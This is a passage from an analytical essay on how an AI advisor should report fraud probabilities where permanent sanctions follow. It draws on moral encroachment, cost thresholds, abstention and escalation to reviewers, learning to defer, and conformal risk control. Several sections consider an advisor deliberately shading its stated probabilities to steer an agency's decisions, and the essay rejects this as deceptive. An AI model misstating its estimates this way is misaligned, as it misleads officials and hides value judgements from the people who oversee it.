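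Accepting a model also carries inductive risk. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, compares two neural networks with roughly the same design. One tells melanomas from harmless moles. The other was built to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its makers offered it as support for a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. The first network is accurate only on white skin, but doctors already have good independent evidence linking a mole's appearance to disease. The links that the second network found are scientifically controversial, and people have used similar theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan therefore argues that accepting the second network's apparent findings requires more outside evidence and more transparency about how it reaches its answers.

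Even a conclusion about what models can do carries this kind of risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a scientific contest in which models predicted people's life outcomes, mostly badly. Wrongly concluding from this that lives are hard to predict may deprive people of well-targeted help, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict may encourage governments to trust algorithms that harm the people they were supposed to benefit. By the same reasoning, an agency should want better evidence before it adopts an advisor for permanent blacklisting than before it uses the same advisor to plan audits. This standard applies to the people who buy and deploy the system, and they can meet it without changing any probability the advisor reports.

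### Can the stakes change what one should believe?

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and argue for moral encroachment, the view that moral stakes affect what a person is justified in believing, even in private. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu imagines a club with 500 guests, 5 of them black, and 50 staff, all of them black. A member sees a well-dressed black man and concludes that he works there. The chance that she is right is 50 in 55, or 91%. Her belief still seems wrong, even though most people would believe it was going to rain if the chance were 90%.

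Basu explains that a belief is justified only if its probability, given the evidence, reaches a threshold set partly by moral considerations. The member risks wronging the man as well as being mistaken about him, so she needs better evidence than she would for a belief about rain. Basu notes the similarity to Rudner's argument. A more modest version of the view ties the stakes to what someone might do. Fritz and Jackson (2020) illustrate it in *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment* with a shipbuilder who sends passengers to sea when the evidence makes it only 85% likely that the ship is sound. On this view, the danger to the passengers helps to explain why she cannot rationally believe that the ship is safe.

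According to Fritz and Jackson, almost all defenders of the stronger version apply it to outright belief and not to credence, which is a person's degree of confidence. If these defenders are right, the stakes could make it wrong for an advisor to assert that a firm is fraudulent based on a 0.91 probability, but the probability would still be 0.91.

Fritz and Jackson doubt that the stronger version can apply to belief alone, and lean towards rejecting it altogether. In *Morality Does Not Encroach*, Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) raise the same doubt with the example of a woman who grips her handbag as a stranger from a marginalised group walks by. She suspects that he will rob her but does not believe it, and if believing it would wrong him, suspecting it presumably does too. Moral encroachment would therefore have to change credences as well, and they argue that even a small change of this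 kind conflicts with the basic rules of probability.

Lowering the probability of guilt because the sanction is permanent has an awkward result. If an advisor gives each of 100 suppliers a 0.8 probability of having committed fraud last year, it should expect 80 of them to be guilty. If the prospect of a permanent ban lowers each probability to 0.5, it should expect 50, but that prospect cannot change how many suppliers committed fraud. Goodsell and Hawthorne suggest that the wrong in the club case may lie in something other than the belief, such as demanding a coat from a man who isn't wearing a staff uniform. On that account, the listing wrongs an honest supplier, but the 0.8 may have been reasonable.

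Still, the 91% seems to be missing something, and Jorgensen (2021) explains it more usefully in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*. She suggests that harming someone intentionally requires a credence that is both high and resilient, meaning that few new facts would bring it below the threshold. The more harmful the act, the more resilient the credence must be. Statistics about similar people cannot provide enough resilience by themselves. In the club, for example, a guest badge would immediately overturn the 91%.

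Suppose an advisor assigns two suppliers the same 0.96 probability of fraud. The first resembles past fraudsters in size, age and sector. The second has bank records showing payments to a purchasing officer. Both exceed the cost formula's threshold of 0.952, but by Jorgensen's standard only the second is a candidate for a permanent ban. I think this is the best form of the demand for stronger evidence. To meet it, the advisor has to say what evidence its number is based on, and lowering the first supplier's number is not a substitute.

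### Three things people call hedging

People use "hedging" to describe three ways an advisor can be careful, which are not equally honest. The advisor can lower the probability it states, reserve strong words such as "high risk" for stronger cases, or describe the limits of its evidence.

An advisor that assesses the probability at 0.8 but reports 0.6 is being misleading, even if its motive is good. Rudner and Douglas give it no reason to do this, and neither does the version of moral encroachment that most of its defenders accept.

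Reserving a word for stronger cases can be honest, because someone has to decide when the word applies. *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (Pruss, 2021) describes how American courts use tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. If 60 out of 100 similar people were rearrested, a tool could give the defendant a 60% risk. A numerical threshold then determines who counts as "high risk", and those people may get longer sentences. The arrest data can't determine where that threshold should go, so the harm from each kind of error is a proper basis for choosing it. The word misleads when readers don't know the threshold, or when the threshold differs between offices. If "high risk" means above 0.5 to the auditor and above 0.95 to the blacklisting team, the team will misread the auditor's "high risk" as meaning above 0.95.

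Readers also disagree about what words for probability mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, while a State Department official had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

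*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) shows that people generally took the panel's probability terms to mean less extreme probabilities than the panel intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Their estimates came closer to the intended values when the numerical range appeared next to the word. An advisor that writes "likely" instead of "very likely" out of caution therefore has little idea how far it has moved the reader's estimate. A simple remedy is to put a number beside the word.

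An advisor can state the limits of its evidence without misleading anyone if the statement is true and specific. "This assessment may contain errors" is true of every file, so the official learns nothing from it. It is far more useful to know that nobody has tested the signature, and that a test would move the probability to 0.97 or 0.40, depending on the result. Accurate caveats can still bias a report if the advisor applies them selectively, for example by questioning every witness against the firm and none in its favour.

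### What to do about a careless threshold

Shading would correct the decisions of the agency that lists everyone above 0.5. If the advisor divides every supplier's odds of fraud by 20, a true probability of 0.952 becomes 0.5, so the agency makes the same decisions it would have made with the proper threshold. The supplier at 0.8, whose odds are 4 to 1, is reported at 1 to 5, or about 0.17, and the agency doesn't list it. This saves 3.2 units of harm on each file at 0.8.

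Shading the number harms its other users. The auditor with a threshold of 0.1 will now skip every supplier whose true probability is below about 0.69. For a supplier at 0.4, the agency gains nothing, because under its rule it would have left the firm alone anyway, while the auditor's expected cost rises from 0.6 to 3.6. An advisor could instead shade only the suppliers between 0.5 and 0.952 and report 0.49 for all of them, so that the auditor would still visit. But more than half of the suppliers reported at 0.49 will turn out to be fraudulent, so officials committed to their 0.5 rule will lower the threshold, and the cycle of shading and correction described earlier will begin.

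The advisor may also have misunderstood the rule, since a careless rule and a sensible one can look the same from a single file. Perhaps a score above 0.5 only opens a hearing that clears nearly every honest firm, so the average harm of a wrongful referral is 1 unit rather than 20. Acting at 0.8 then has an expected harm of 0.2 units, compared with 0.8 for doing nothing, so shading the score makes things worse.

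The advisor could also give the probability but withhold the label "high risk". This works only if the sanction rule depends on the label. If the rule uses the probability, the advisor would have to withhold that too, which amounts to declining the case. The result would then depend on how the agency handles cases with no assessment.

The advisor can instead state the mismatch openly. It reports a 0.8 probability of fraud and adds that a cut-off of 0.5 treats a wrongful listing as no worse than a missed fraud. It explains that at 0.8, listing does more harm than good if a wrongful listing is more than four times as bad as a missed fraud. The auditor can still use the 0.8. An official who knows about the hearing can explain why the ratio is lower than it looks, and one who has no answer has learned that the rule needs changing. The advisor only has to show what the rule assumes, without claiming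 that the right ratio is 20. Experiments are needed to establish whether current models make such comparisons reliably when told the costs.

When a person reads the report, this is clearly better than shading the number. It fails if software extracts the 0.8 and discards the rest, because the firm is then listed as before. But even then, the advisor can refuse to give the software a number or ask for a person to take the case, neither of which deceives anyone.

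### Who sets the costs, and when they reverse

The figure of 20 has so far gone unquestioned. The agency is the obvious body to set this ratio, but its officials may get more blame for the fraud they miss than for the honest firm they ruin, which could make 0.5 look reasonable to them. If the developer builds a ratio into the model, the same ratio will apply at every agency that uses it, regardless of the agency's sanctions or local law. Rudner thought that scientists should make their value judgements explicit, and warned against making them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". Shading a probability hides the value judgement from the people who could challenge it.

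The law sometimes settles how much evidence is required. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Sabera, 2025) contrasts the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in common-law civil cases, with proof beyond reasonable doubt, which common-law countries require for a criminal conviction. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone gave a famous justification for the stricter standard, that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is exactly ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of a hundred to one, which raises the threshold to about 0.99.

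These ratios measure how bad one error is relative to the other, not how many of each a good system will make. In the earlier screening example, the department that listed only the 40 suppliers at 0.975 wronged one firm and missed 61 frauds. It used a ratio of 20, but its errors came out at 61 to 1 because of how the probabilities were spread. An official who tried to enforce Blackstone's ratio by counting mistakes could arrive at quite a different threshold.

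Blackstone's ratio also assumes that letting a guilty person go is the lesser harm, and in child protection that may be false. If a wrongful bar does 20 units of harm and a missed abuser does 80, the threshold for barring is the 0.2 worked out earlier. An advisor that is habitually lenient about permanent sanctions would do serious damage here. If it reports a true probability of 0.3 as 0.15, and the agency doesn't bar the worker, the expected harm is 24 units instead of 14.

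The debate over moral encroachment similarly overlooks the harm that withholding belief can do. In *Moral Encroachment, Symmetry, and Believing Against the Evidence*, von Klemperer points out that theories of the kind Basu defends only ever make a belief harder to justify. In one of Goodsell and Hawthorne's examples of harmful doubt, a man doubts a friend's true report of sexual assault because he has heard from a credible source that her medical treatment can cause false memories. Von Klemperer argues that if the risk of harming someone can raise the amount of evidence needed for belief, it should also be able to lower it, and the theory will then sometimes require people to believe against the evidence. An advisor that adjusted its probabilities to avoid harm would face the same problem in child protection, because the worker's interests would favor a lower probability and the child's a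 higher one.

A threshold of 0.2 is also hard to accept because, if 100 workers each have a probability of exactly 0.2, barring them all means barring 80 innocent people. Sabera would reject such a trade for punishment, arguing that the state should never punish people because of a prediction about what they may do, however grave the danger. The Disclosure and Barring Service's separate test for past conduct is a similar safeguard. The danger to children can justify barring a worker on modest evidence of future harm, but it does not lower the standard for what the worker has already done.

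Irreversible harm on both sides does justify more investigation before a decision. Harms of 20 and 80 units give the same threshold for barring someone as harms of 1 and 4, but the larger harms make it more valuable to find out the truth. At a probability of 0.2, deciding without further inquiry has an expected harm of 16 units in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A conclusive check with a burden of 2 units is therefore worthwhile in the first case but not the second. If that check is an interview with a witness nobody has contacted, the advisor can help by naming the witness.

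## The case for abstaining or passing the case to a person

A check is more useful before a permanent sanction than after it, because an error found afterward cannot be corrected. An advisor that expects such a sanction can therefore withhold its verdict, without misstating a probability, by abstaining or passing the case to a person.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed the value of this kind of delay for land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered a wilderness area that nobody could restore after development, at a time when the benefits of preserving it were uncertain. An owner who waits can learn more about those benefits and still build later, whereas building rules out preservation for good. The chance to learn therefore adds to the value of preservation, even for a planner who has no dislike of risk. Economists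 call this added value quasi-option value, and a planner who treats the choice as now or never leaves it out.

Suppose a supplier has a 0.96 probability of fraud and, as before, debarring an honest firm does 20 units of harm and missing a fraud does 1. Bank records due in a month will settle the matter, and a fraudulent firm would do 0.1 units of harm in the meantime. Debarring the firm now would do an expected 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 units of harm. Waiting would do an expected 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096, so the agency should wait, even though 0.96 is above its sanction threshold of 0.952. If the agency could instead suspend the firm for the month, and suspending an honest firm did 2 units of harm, the expected harm would be 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. This is slightly less than the harm from waiting, so an agency with this reversible option should use it immediately.

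Waiting helps the agency decide only if it will learn something in the meantime. If no new evidence, such as bank records, is coming, each month of delay costs the agency money without improving its decision. Delay can also cause permanent harm, because a care worker who stays in post during an inquiry may abuse a child. Moving the worker to duties without contact with children may then be the best way to gain time.

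Abstaining may not even delay the outcome, because the downstream rule determines what happens to a case without a verdict. If the agency clears every supplier that its advisor declines to assess, abstaining on a firm at 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.8. If the agency permanently blocks them, the expected loss is 4. An advisor that doesn't know which rule applies can't tell whether abstaining clears the firm or permanently blocks it. Escalating the case avoids this problem, as long as a person takes it.

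### When a review is the cheapest choice

In papers on character recognition from 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should abstain. If the penalty is 1 for each misread character and c for each abstention, the machine should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is at least 1 − c.

Debarment needs two limits, because its two errors have different costs. Let c be the cost of a review that always finds the right answer. Escalation is then cheaper than leaving a supplier alone if c is below p × C_FN, and cheaper than debarring it if c is below (1 − p) × C_FP. Both are true when

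c / C_FN < p < 1 − c / C_FP.

With costs of 1 and 20 for the errors and 0.3 for a review, the agency should escalate every supplier between 0.30 and 0.985. It should leave suppliers below that band alone and debar those above it. The band narrows as reviews become more expensive:

| Cost of a review | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.985 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.970 |
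| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.955 |

As the cost of a review rises, the lower limit moves 20 times as fast as the upper one. When the cost doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, most of the suppliers who are no longer reviewed go free, because they fall between 0.30 and 0.60. Only those between 0.970 and 0.985 lose their review and face debarment. At a cost of about 0.952 the limits meet, and the agency is back to a single threshold.

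In the earlier screening example, the best policy without reviews was to debar the 40 suppliers at 0.975, which led to 81 units of harm in total. If each review counts as 0.3 units of harm, those 40 fall inside the band. Reviewing them adds 12 units but spares the one honest firm among them, so the total drops to 73. If each review counted as only 0.1 units, the agency should also review the 248 suppliers at about 0.21, and the total would drop to 38.8. Ten of those units come from frauds that the model never flagged, which escalation cannot catch.

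### Fewer answers, fewer mistakes

These limits apply to probabilities, but many systems produce only a confidence score of uncertain meaning. Selective classification works with any such score. The system answers when the score is above a cut-off and abstains otherwise. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

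Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, measured this trade-off on requests to IT help desks. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies sorted 9,567 test tickets into eight queues, with these results:

| Cut-off | Coverage | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% |
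| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% |

Each further gain in accuracy takes more human work. Introducing a cut-off of 0.50 prevents one wrong routing for about every 2 tickets that a person has to sort, assuming that people sort them correctly. Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 prevents one for about every 22 additional tickets. When Gupta counted one wrong routing as equal to 5 human sorts, the best cut-off on separate data was 0.60. When it counted as 20, the best cut-off rose to 0.79. An agency that imposes a permanent sanction is closer to the second situation, and should expect to hand over about half its cases if its model performs like this one.

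The cut-off of 0.60 also shows why an agency should not read a score as a probability. At a cost ratio of 5, the system should answer whenever it has at least a 0.80 chance of being right. But the model was right on about 85% of tickets that scored between 0.60 and 0.70, so its scores understated its accuracy. If the help desk had set the cut-off at 0.80, people would have sorted many tickets that they could have left to the model.

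Language models had the opposite problem. Gupta prompted four small ones, with and without examples, to sort 1,000 of the tickets. None got half of them right, partly because the prompts named the queues without defining them. GPT-4o-mini, when given examples, reported complete confidence on every ticket and was right on 46%. After Gupta rescaled the scores to match the models' actual accuracy, seven of the eight set-ups abstained on every ticket, and the other answered 19. These models are far behind the current frontier, but the same limitation applies to any model that gives every answer the same score. Rescaling can lower that score from 100% to 46%, but it can't show which answers are correct.

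### When the reviewer is worse than the model

Selective classification methods don't factor in who receives the cases that the model declines. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that this is a mistake. In their example, a model for detecting melanoma is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible ones to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues therefore propose learning to defer, in which training compares the model's likely error on each case with that of the person who would take over.

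A small reviewer error rate matters a lot when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a reviewer costs 0.3 and is wrong 5% of the time, whether the supplier is honest or fraudulent. The escalation band shrinks from 0.30–0.985 to about 0.67–0.98. At a 0.5 probability of fraud, leaving the supplier alone has an expected cost of 0.5, while escalating has an expected cost of 0.825, because the reviewer will sometimes ruin an honest firm that would otherwise have been left alone. The error rate of real reviewers is therefore one of the main facts an agency needs.

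Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients. They had few data on real decision-makers, so they used a second model with some extra information as a stand-in for the human. In one test they made the stand-in unreliable by flipping 30% of its predictions about younger defendants. The model that had learned to defer sent it fewer of those cases and more of the older defendants' cases. At every rate of deferral, the combined system was more accurate than one that deferred based only on the model's own confidence. The best combinations also outperformed both the model and the stand-in working alone. A model can evidently learn to avoid a reviewer's weak spots when they are stable, but it has less to learn from when an official is careful one day and rushed another.

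Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, supply a way to train such a system. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Training cannot easily optimise the number of mistakes directly, because that number changes in jumps, so they use a smoother substitute. The model produces a score for each possible answer and one more for "defer". A standard formula (softmax) turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For a case with true answer y on which the expert said m, the loss is

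−log(share of y) − [m = y] × log(share of "defer").

The first term penalises the model for giving a small share to the true answer. The second penalises it for giving a small share to "defer", but only on cases the expert got right, because the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 if the expert was wrong. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, so training pushes the model to find the answer itself. When the expert was right, the two terms compete, because a larger share for one option leaves less for the others.

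Training with this loss teaches the model to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the model is. Suppose the probability of fraud is 0.8 and the expert is right on 90% of similar files. The loss is lowest when the shares for "fraud", "honest" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.8 : 0.2 : 0.9, so the model defers. If the expert is right on only 70%, "fraud" has the largest share and the model gives that answer. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss gives the best rule if the model is flexible enough to represent it.

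A more general form of their loss handles options with unequal penalties. It weights each option's term by how much lower that option's penalty is than the worst option's. If a perfect review has a penalty of 0.3, the weights for an honest supplier are 20 for "honest", 19.7 for "defer" and 0 for "fraud". For a fraudulent supplier they are 0, 0.7 and 1. When these weights are averaged using the probability of fraud, "defer" has the largest average exactly when that probability is between 0.30 and 0.985, so the training method agrees with Chow's reasoning.

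They also explain why training the two parts together can help. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model is simple enough to learn only one group well. If the model trains alone, it tries to fit both groups and fits neither. If it trains with the expert's record, it can concentrate on the smaller group.

All this requires past cases that record both the expert's decision and, separately, the correct answer. A debarring agency often has only the decision. If it treats its officials' past rulings as the correct answers, the officials will appear to have been right every time, and the model will learn to defer to them in every case.

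An agency may also have several reviewers, such as an accountant and a handwriting examiner. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extend the method so that the model also selects which reviewer gets the case. They found that the extended version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss can produce estimates above 1 for an expert's probability of being right, and that an error about one expert can spread to the estimates for the others. Scoring each expert separately avoids both problems in theory. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) allow a different cost for each expert, so that an expensive specialist gets only the cases that justify the fee.

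Training a system to defer to experts usually means having every expert judge every past case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that asks at most one expert about each case, and is more likely to ask when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. An agency could therefore set up a deferral system using less of its specialists' time, though this would not reduce the number of live cases they have to review.

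### A guarantee that holds on average

An agency may want a limit on how often its system makes a certain mistake. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to choose a cut-off that comes with such a limit, even if the model's scores are poor. For a system that debars suppliers automatically above a cut-off and escalates others, the steps would be:

1. Collect past suppliers whose guilt or innocence the agency has established and whose files played no part in training, say 9,999 of them.
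2. Define a loss that has a maximum and never rises as the cut-off rises. Here it is 1 if an honest supplier scores above the cut-off, and 0 otherwise.
3. Choose the highest acceptable average loss, α. A value of 0.001 allows one wrongful debarment per 1,000 suppliers screened.
4. Find the lowest cut-off at which (total loss + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than α, where n is the number of past suppliers. Here that means at most 9 honest suppliers above the cut-off.
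5. Use that cut-off for the next supplier.

The added 1 accounts for the next supplier by assuming that the system will get that case wrong. The method guarantees that the chance of the next supplier being both honest and debarred is at most 0.001, averaged over the possible sets of past suppliers and the possible next supplier. With fewer than 999 past suppliers, no useful cut-off could meet this target, even if the model had never made a mistake. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set the method to miss at most 10% of the polyp area on average. It missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

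The guarantee may be weaker than it sounds. A limit of one wrongful debarment per 1,000 suppliers screened allows 10 in a pool of 10,000. If the agency debars 40 suppliers from that pool, a quarter of them could be innocent without breaching the guarantee. The agency would probably prefer to limit the share of innocent firms among those it debars, but that share can go up as the cut-off rises. If the highest-scoring supplier is honest, a cut-off strict enough to debar only that supplier makes the share 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail by almost any amount for losses that can increase in this way.

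*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) presents a version that limits the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. The limit includes an allowance for how far the cut-off would move if one past case were removed. This allowance is small when the model ranks cases well, because removing one case then barely changes the cut-off. With 1,999 past cases, a 5% target and an average shift of three places in the ranking, the limit rises from 5% to about 5.3%.

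A good average can also hide poor results for one group. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested a related method that returns a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that the set will usually include the true one. On records of truck components, of which 1.7% had failed, the method met its overall target of 90%, but for the failed components the sets included the true answer less than 1% of the time. Setting a separate cut-off for each class raised this to about 90%. Fraudulent suppliers are even rarer in the screening example, so an agency that checked only the overall figure could satisfy its guarantee while being wrong about nearly every fraudulent supplier.

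The guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the old ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a formula for how much the error rate could rise, which adds up the differences between the distribution of the new case and that of each past case. If each difference is just 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the sum over 9,999 past cases is almost 10, so the formula no longer rules out any error rate. The actual rise may be much smaller, but the agency can't know that without fresh cases. Debarment makes it likely that new cases will differ from old ones, because fraudsters who learn what gets a firm debarred will change their invoices.

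### Unsure of the answer, or unable to answer

A single score may also mix up two reasons to abstain. The advisor may have relevant evidence but still be likely to be wrong, or the evidence may not allow an answer at all. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) finds that language models need separate scores for the two. Wagner put answerable and unanswerable questions to five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and recorded the confidence of each answer and the model's internal activity just before answering.

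Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it was a poor guide to whether a question could be answered at all. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, a confidence-based score ranked the answerable one higher only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity did so 97% to 99% of the time. But much of that success came from the wording of the questions, since a classifier using only their words reached 87%.

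Wagner therefore ran a harder test with real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption. Confidence was close to useless, at 50% to 58%, and the classifier based on internal activity fell to between 69% and 73%. Telling the models to look for false assumptions did not help much. One model challenged 74% of the false assumptions but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner used the internal classifier to decide which questions got that instruction, the same model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions.

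Officials often ask questions that contain assumptions. If an official asks why a supplier concealed its payments, and the supplier concealed nothing, an advisor that answers the question as asked will give a motive for something that never happened. This can happen even when the advisor is highly confident in its answer. Conflicting evidence and missing evidence are both reasons to abstain, but they call for different remedies. A second reader may help if the invoices in a file contradict each other. If the contract is missing, someone has to obtain it, because more readers would not help.

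The evidence for using two scores in practice is still limited. On one model with 8 billion parameters, a policy with a separate cut-off for each score kept 12 of the 16 correct answers in the test while meeting Wagner's limits on both kinds of mistake. A policy based on confidence alone kept 5. Merging the two scores into one kept 13, but then the system could not report which problem had made it abstain. These are very small numbers from small models answering general-knowledge questions, so the same figures may not hold for a large model reading a fraud file. Whether a model abstains at all also depends on whether its training rewarded abstaining.

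### What to send the reviewer

"Please review" leaves a reviewer to start from the beginning. A useful escalation contains the estimate, the evidence on both sides, what is missing and what would settle the case. For an invented supplier suspected of bribing a purchasing officer, it might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.70 probability that the supplier bribed the officer |
| Evidence for | Three payments to an account in the officer's surname, each within a week of a contract award (pages 12, 31 and 40) |
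| Evidence against | The supplier employs someone with the same surname, and the payments match that person's grade (page 58) |
| Missing | The full name of the account holder |
| What would settle it | Confirmation from the bank. If the account is the officer's, the probability rises to 0.99. If it is the employee's, it falls to 0.12 |

Asking the bank, as in the last row, may save the most work because either answer moves the supplier above or below the escalation band. If there is a two-thirds chance that the account is the officer's, asking the bank and then following the limits leaves an expected loss of about 0.17, compared with 0.30 for a full review. Asking is therefore better if the request itself adds a loss of less than about 0.13.

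The advisor should give page numbers for the evidence against the sanction as well as the evidence for it, because a reviewer with little time will check what is easy to find. It should also say which problem made it escalate, because the reviewer needs to use judgement if the documents conflict but needs to make a phone call if the account holder's name is not in the file.

If software reads the advisor's output before a person does, escalation has to be one of the answers the software recognises. The advisor's estimate should go in the text for the reviewer, outside the field the software reads.

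### Too few reviewers

One objection to escalation is that an agency buys an advisor because it has too few people, and an advisor that escalates every case returns all the work to its staff. Seven of Gupta's eight set-ups would have escalated every case. Low coverage is therefore a reason to find a better model or improve its instructions, and an agency should measure coverage before it relies on escalation as a safeguard.

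When the model is good but reviewers are scarce, the question is which cases to review first. In the supplier example, a perfect review prevents an expected loss equal to the smaller of p and 20 × (1 − p). That loss is 0.50 when p = 0.50 and 0.95 when p = 0.95. Reviewers should therefore take the supplier at 0.95 first, even though the model is much less sure about the other one. Reviewing the most uncertain cases first is the wrong order whenever one error is much worse than the other.

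When review time is short, an hour spent on one supplier is also an hour that another doesn't get, so c should include that loss as well as the staff time. Suppose a review takes 0.1 units of staff time, which would put all 288 flagged suppliers in the band, but the agency can review only 40. Setting c anywhere between 0.21 and 0.5 keeps the 40 suppliers at 0.975 in the queue and drops the other 248, who are not sanctioned. That is much better than letting 288 files pile up until a deadline passes and the default rule decides them all.

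I think a shortage of reviewers limits what escalation can achieve, but doesn't undermine the argument for it. Permanent sanctions are usually a small part of an agency's work, and a review that prevents one wrongful debarment saves 20 units. The shortage is a more serious problem for a platform that suspends millions of accounts, where even a narrow band for escalation could contain more cases than any staff could read.

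### The suspicion that comes with a review

Escalation can also harm the person it is supposed to protect. A colleague who hears that a care worker is "under review" may assume the worker did something wrong, and a buyer may withhold a contract until the review ends. The band worked out above doesn't include this harm because it is based only on the reviewer's time.

Suppose an honest supplier loses 0.5 units whenever it goes under review. The expected loss from escalation is then 0.3 + 0.5 × (1 − p), and the lower limit of the band rises from 0.30 to about 0.53. The upper limit barely moves. A supplier at p = 0.97 would have been debarred without the review, so a delayed contract is a small loss compared with the chance to be cleared. But a supplier at p = 0.40 would have faced no sanction, and the review only exposes it to suspicion. The objection is therefore a good reason to escalate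 fewer of the weaker cases, but not to skip the review before a permanent sanction.

Stating the estimate helps with the reviewer, who might otherwise guess that the advisor found something bad. From an estimate of 0.55, the reviewer can see that nearly half of such suppliers are honest. Stating it doesn't help with outsiders, who learn only that a review is open. An agency can make an open review less of a sign of suspicion by reviewing some suppliers at random, which also gives it the truth about firms it would otherwise never have checked. However, random reviews use up scarce time, and each one may lose an honest firm a contract if word gets out. The advisor can't control who hears about a review or what they do with the news, but the agency can keep the review confidential, set a deadline for it and forbid its own buyers to act on it until it ends.

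## The case for placing the safeguard in the institution

People who want the safeguard in the institution think the advisor doesn't control most of what protects an innocent firm, such as the confidentiality of a review. No matter how carefully the advisor reports its probability, the firm may lose its business before anyone tells it what it is accused of.

### What the file leaves out

If an advisor correctly gives each of 100 suppliers a 0.8 probability of being dishonest, 20 of them are honest. The advisor cannot tell which 20, but many of them could give the agency evidence of their honesty. One may have the missing contract, and another may be able to show that the J. Smith in the court record is somebody else. The agency has to ask for that evidence, because changing how the advisor reports its estimate will not produce it.

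The agency must notify the supplier of the case and give reasons specific enough to answer. It should hear the answer before listing the firm, because the listing could put it out of business. If the agency can't wait, it can make a provisional entry that lapses unless someone confirms it. Mistakes will still get through, so the supplier also needs an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and compensation if it wins.

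*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains why such protections exist. Bureaucracies make most high-stakes decisions about people. They adopted rules for giving reasons, hearing challenges and correcting errors because individual officials are inconsistent and their reasoning is hard to inspect. A model's reasoning is also hard to inspect, which is a reason to keep these rules. Automation often removes them by accident. In one American system for allocating home care, an assessor had to record whether a patient had any foot problems, and entered "none" because the patient was an amputee. A language model could have interpreted a note about the amputation, but that would not have helped if the software allocating care used only that one field.

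German law on credit scoring shows what notice can involve. A credit agency may count an unpaid debt in a person's score only under certain conditions, such as a final court judgment. Without a judgment or an admission, the usual route requires two written reminders, the first at least four weeks old, and a warning that a credit agency may count the debt. The debtor can block this route by contesting the debt. This lets the person object before a model calculates the score.

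### A listing that can still be undone

Provisional listing reduces the harm of a wrongful listing. Suppose the agency lists a supplier for one month, sends it the evidence and holds a hearing before the entry lapses. As before, a month on the list does an honest firm 2 units of harm, a permanent entry does 20 and a missed fraud does 1. Let p be the probability that the supplier committed fraud. If the hearing's outcome is always correct, listing the supplier has an expected harm of 2 × (1 − p), and leaving it alone has an expected harm of p. Listing therefore does less expected harm when p is above 2/3, compared with a threshold of 0.952 for a permanent entry.

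Real hearings make mistakes. If this one is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, an honest firm loses 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 units on average, and the threshold rises to about 0.75. For the screening example, in which listing nobody does 100 units of harm, the totals are:

| Type of entry | All 288 flagged suppliers listed | Only the 40 at 0.975 listed |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, no hearing | 3,970 | 81 |
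| Provisional, hearing right 95% of the time | 589 | 66 |
| Provisional, hearing always right | 406 | 63 |

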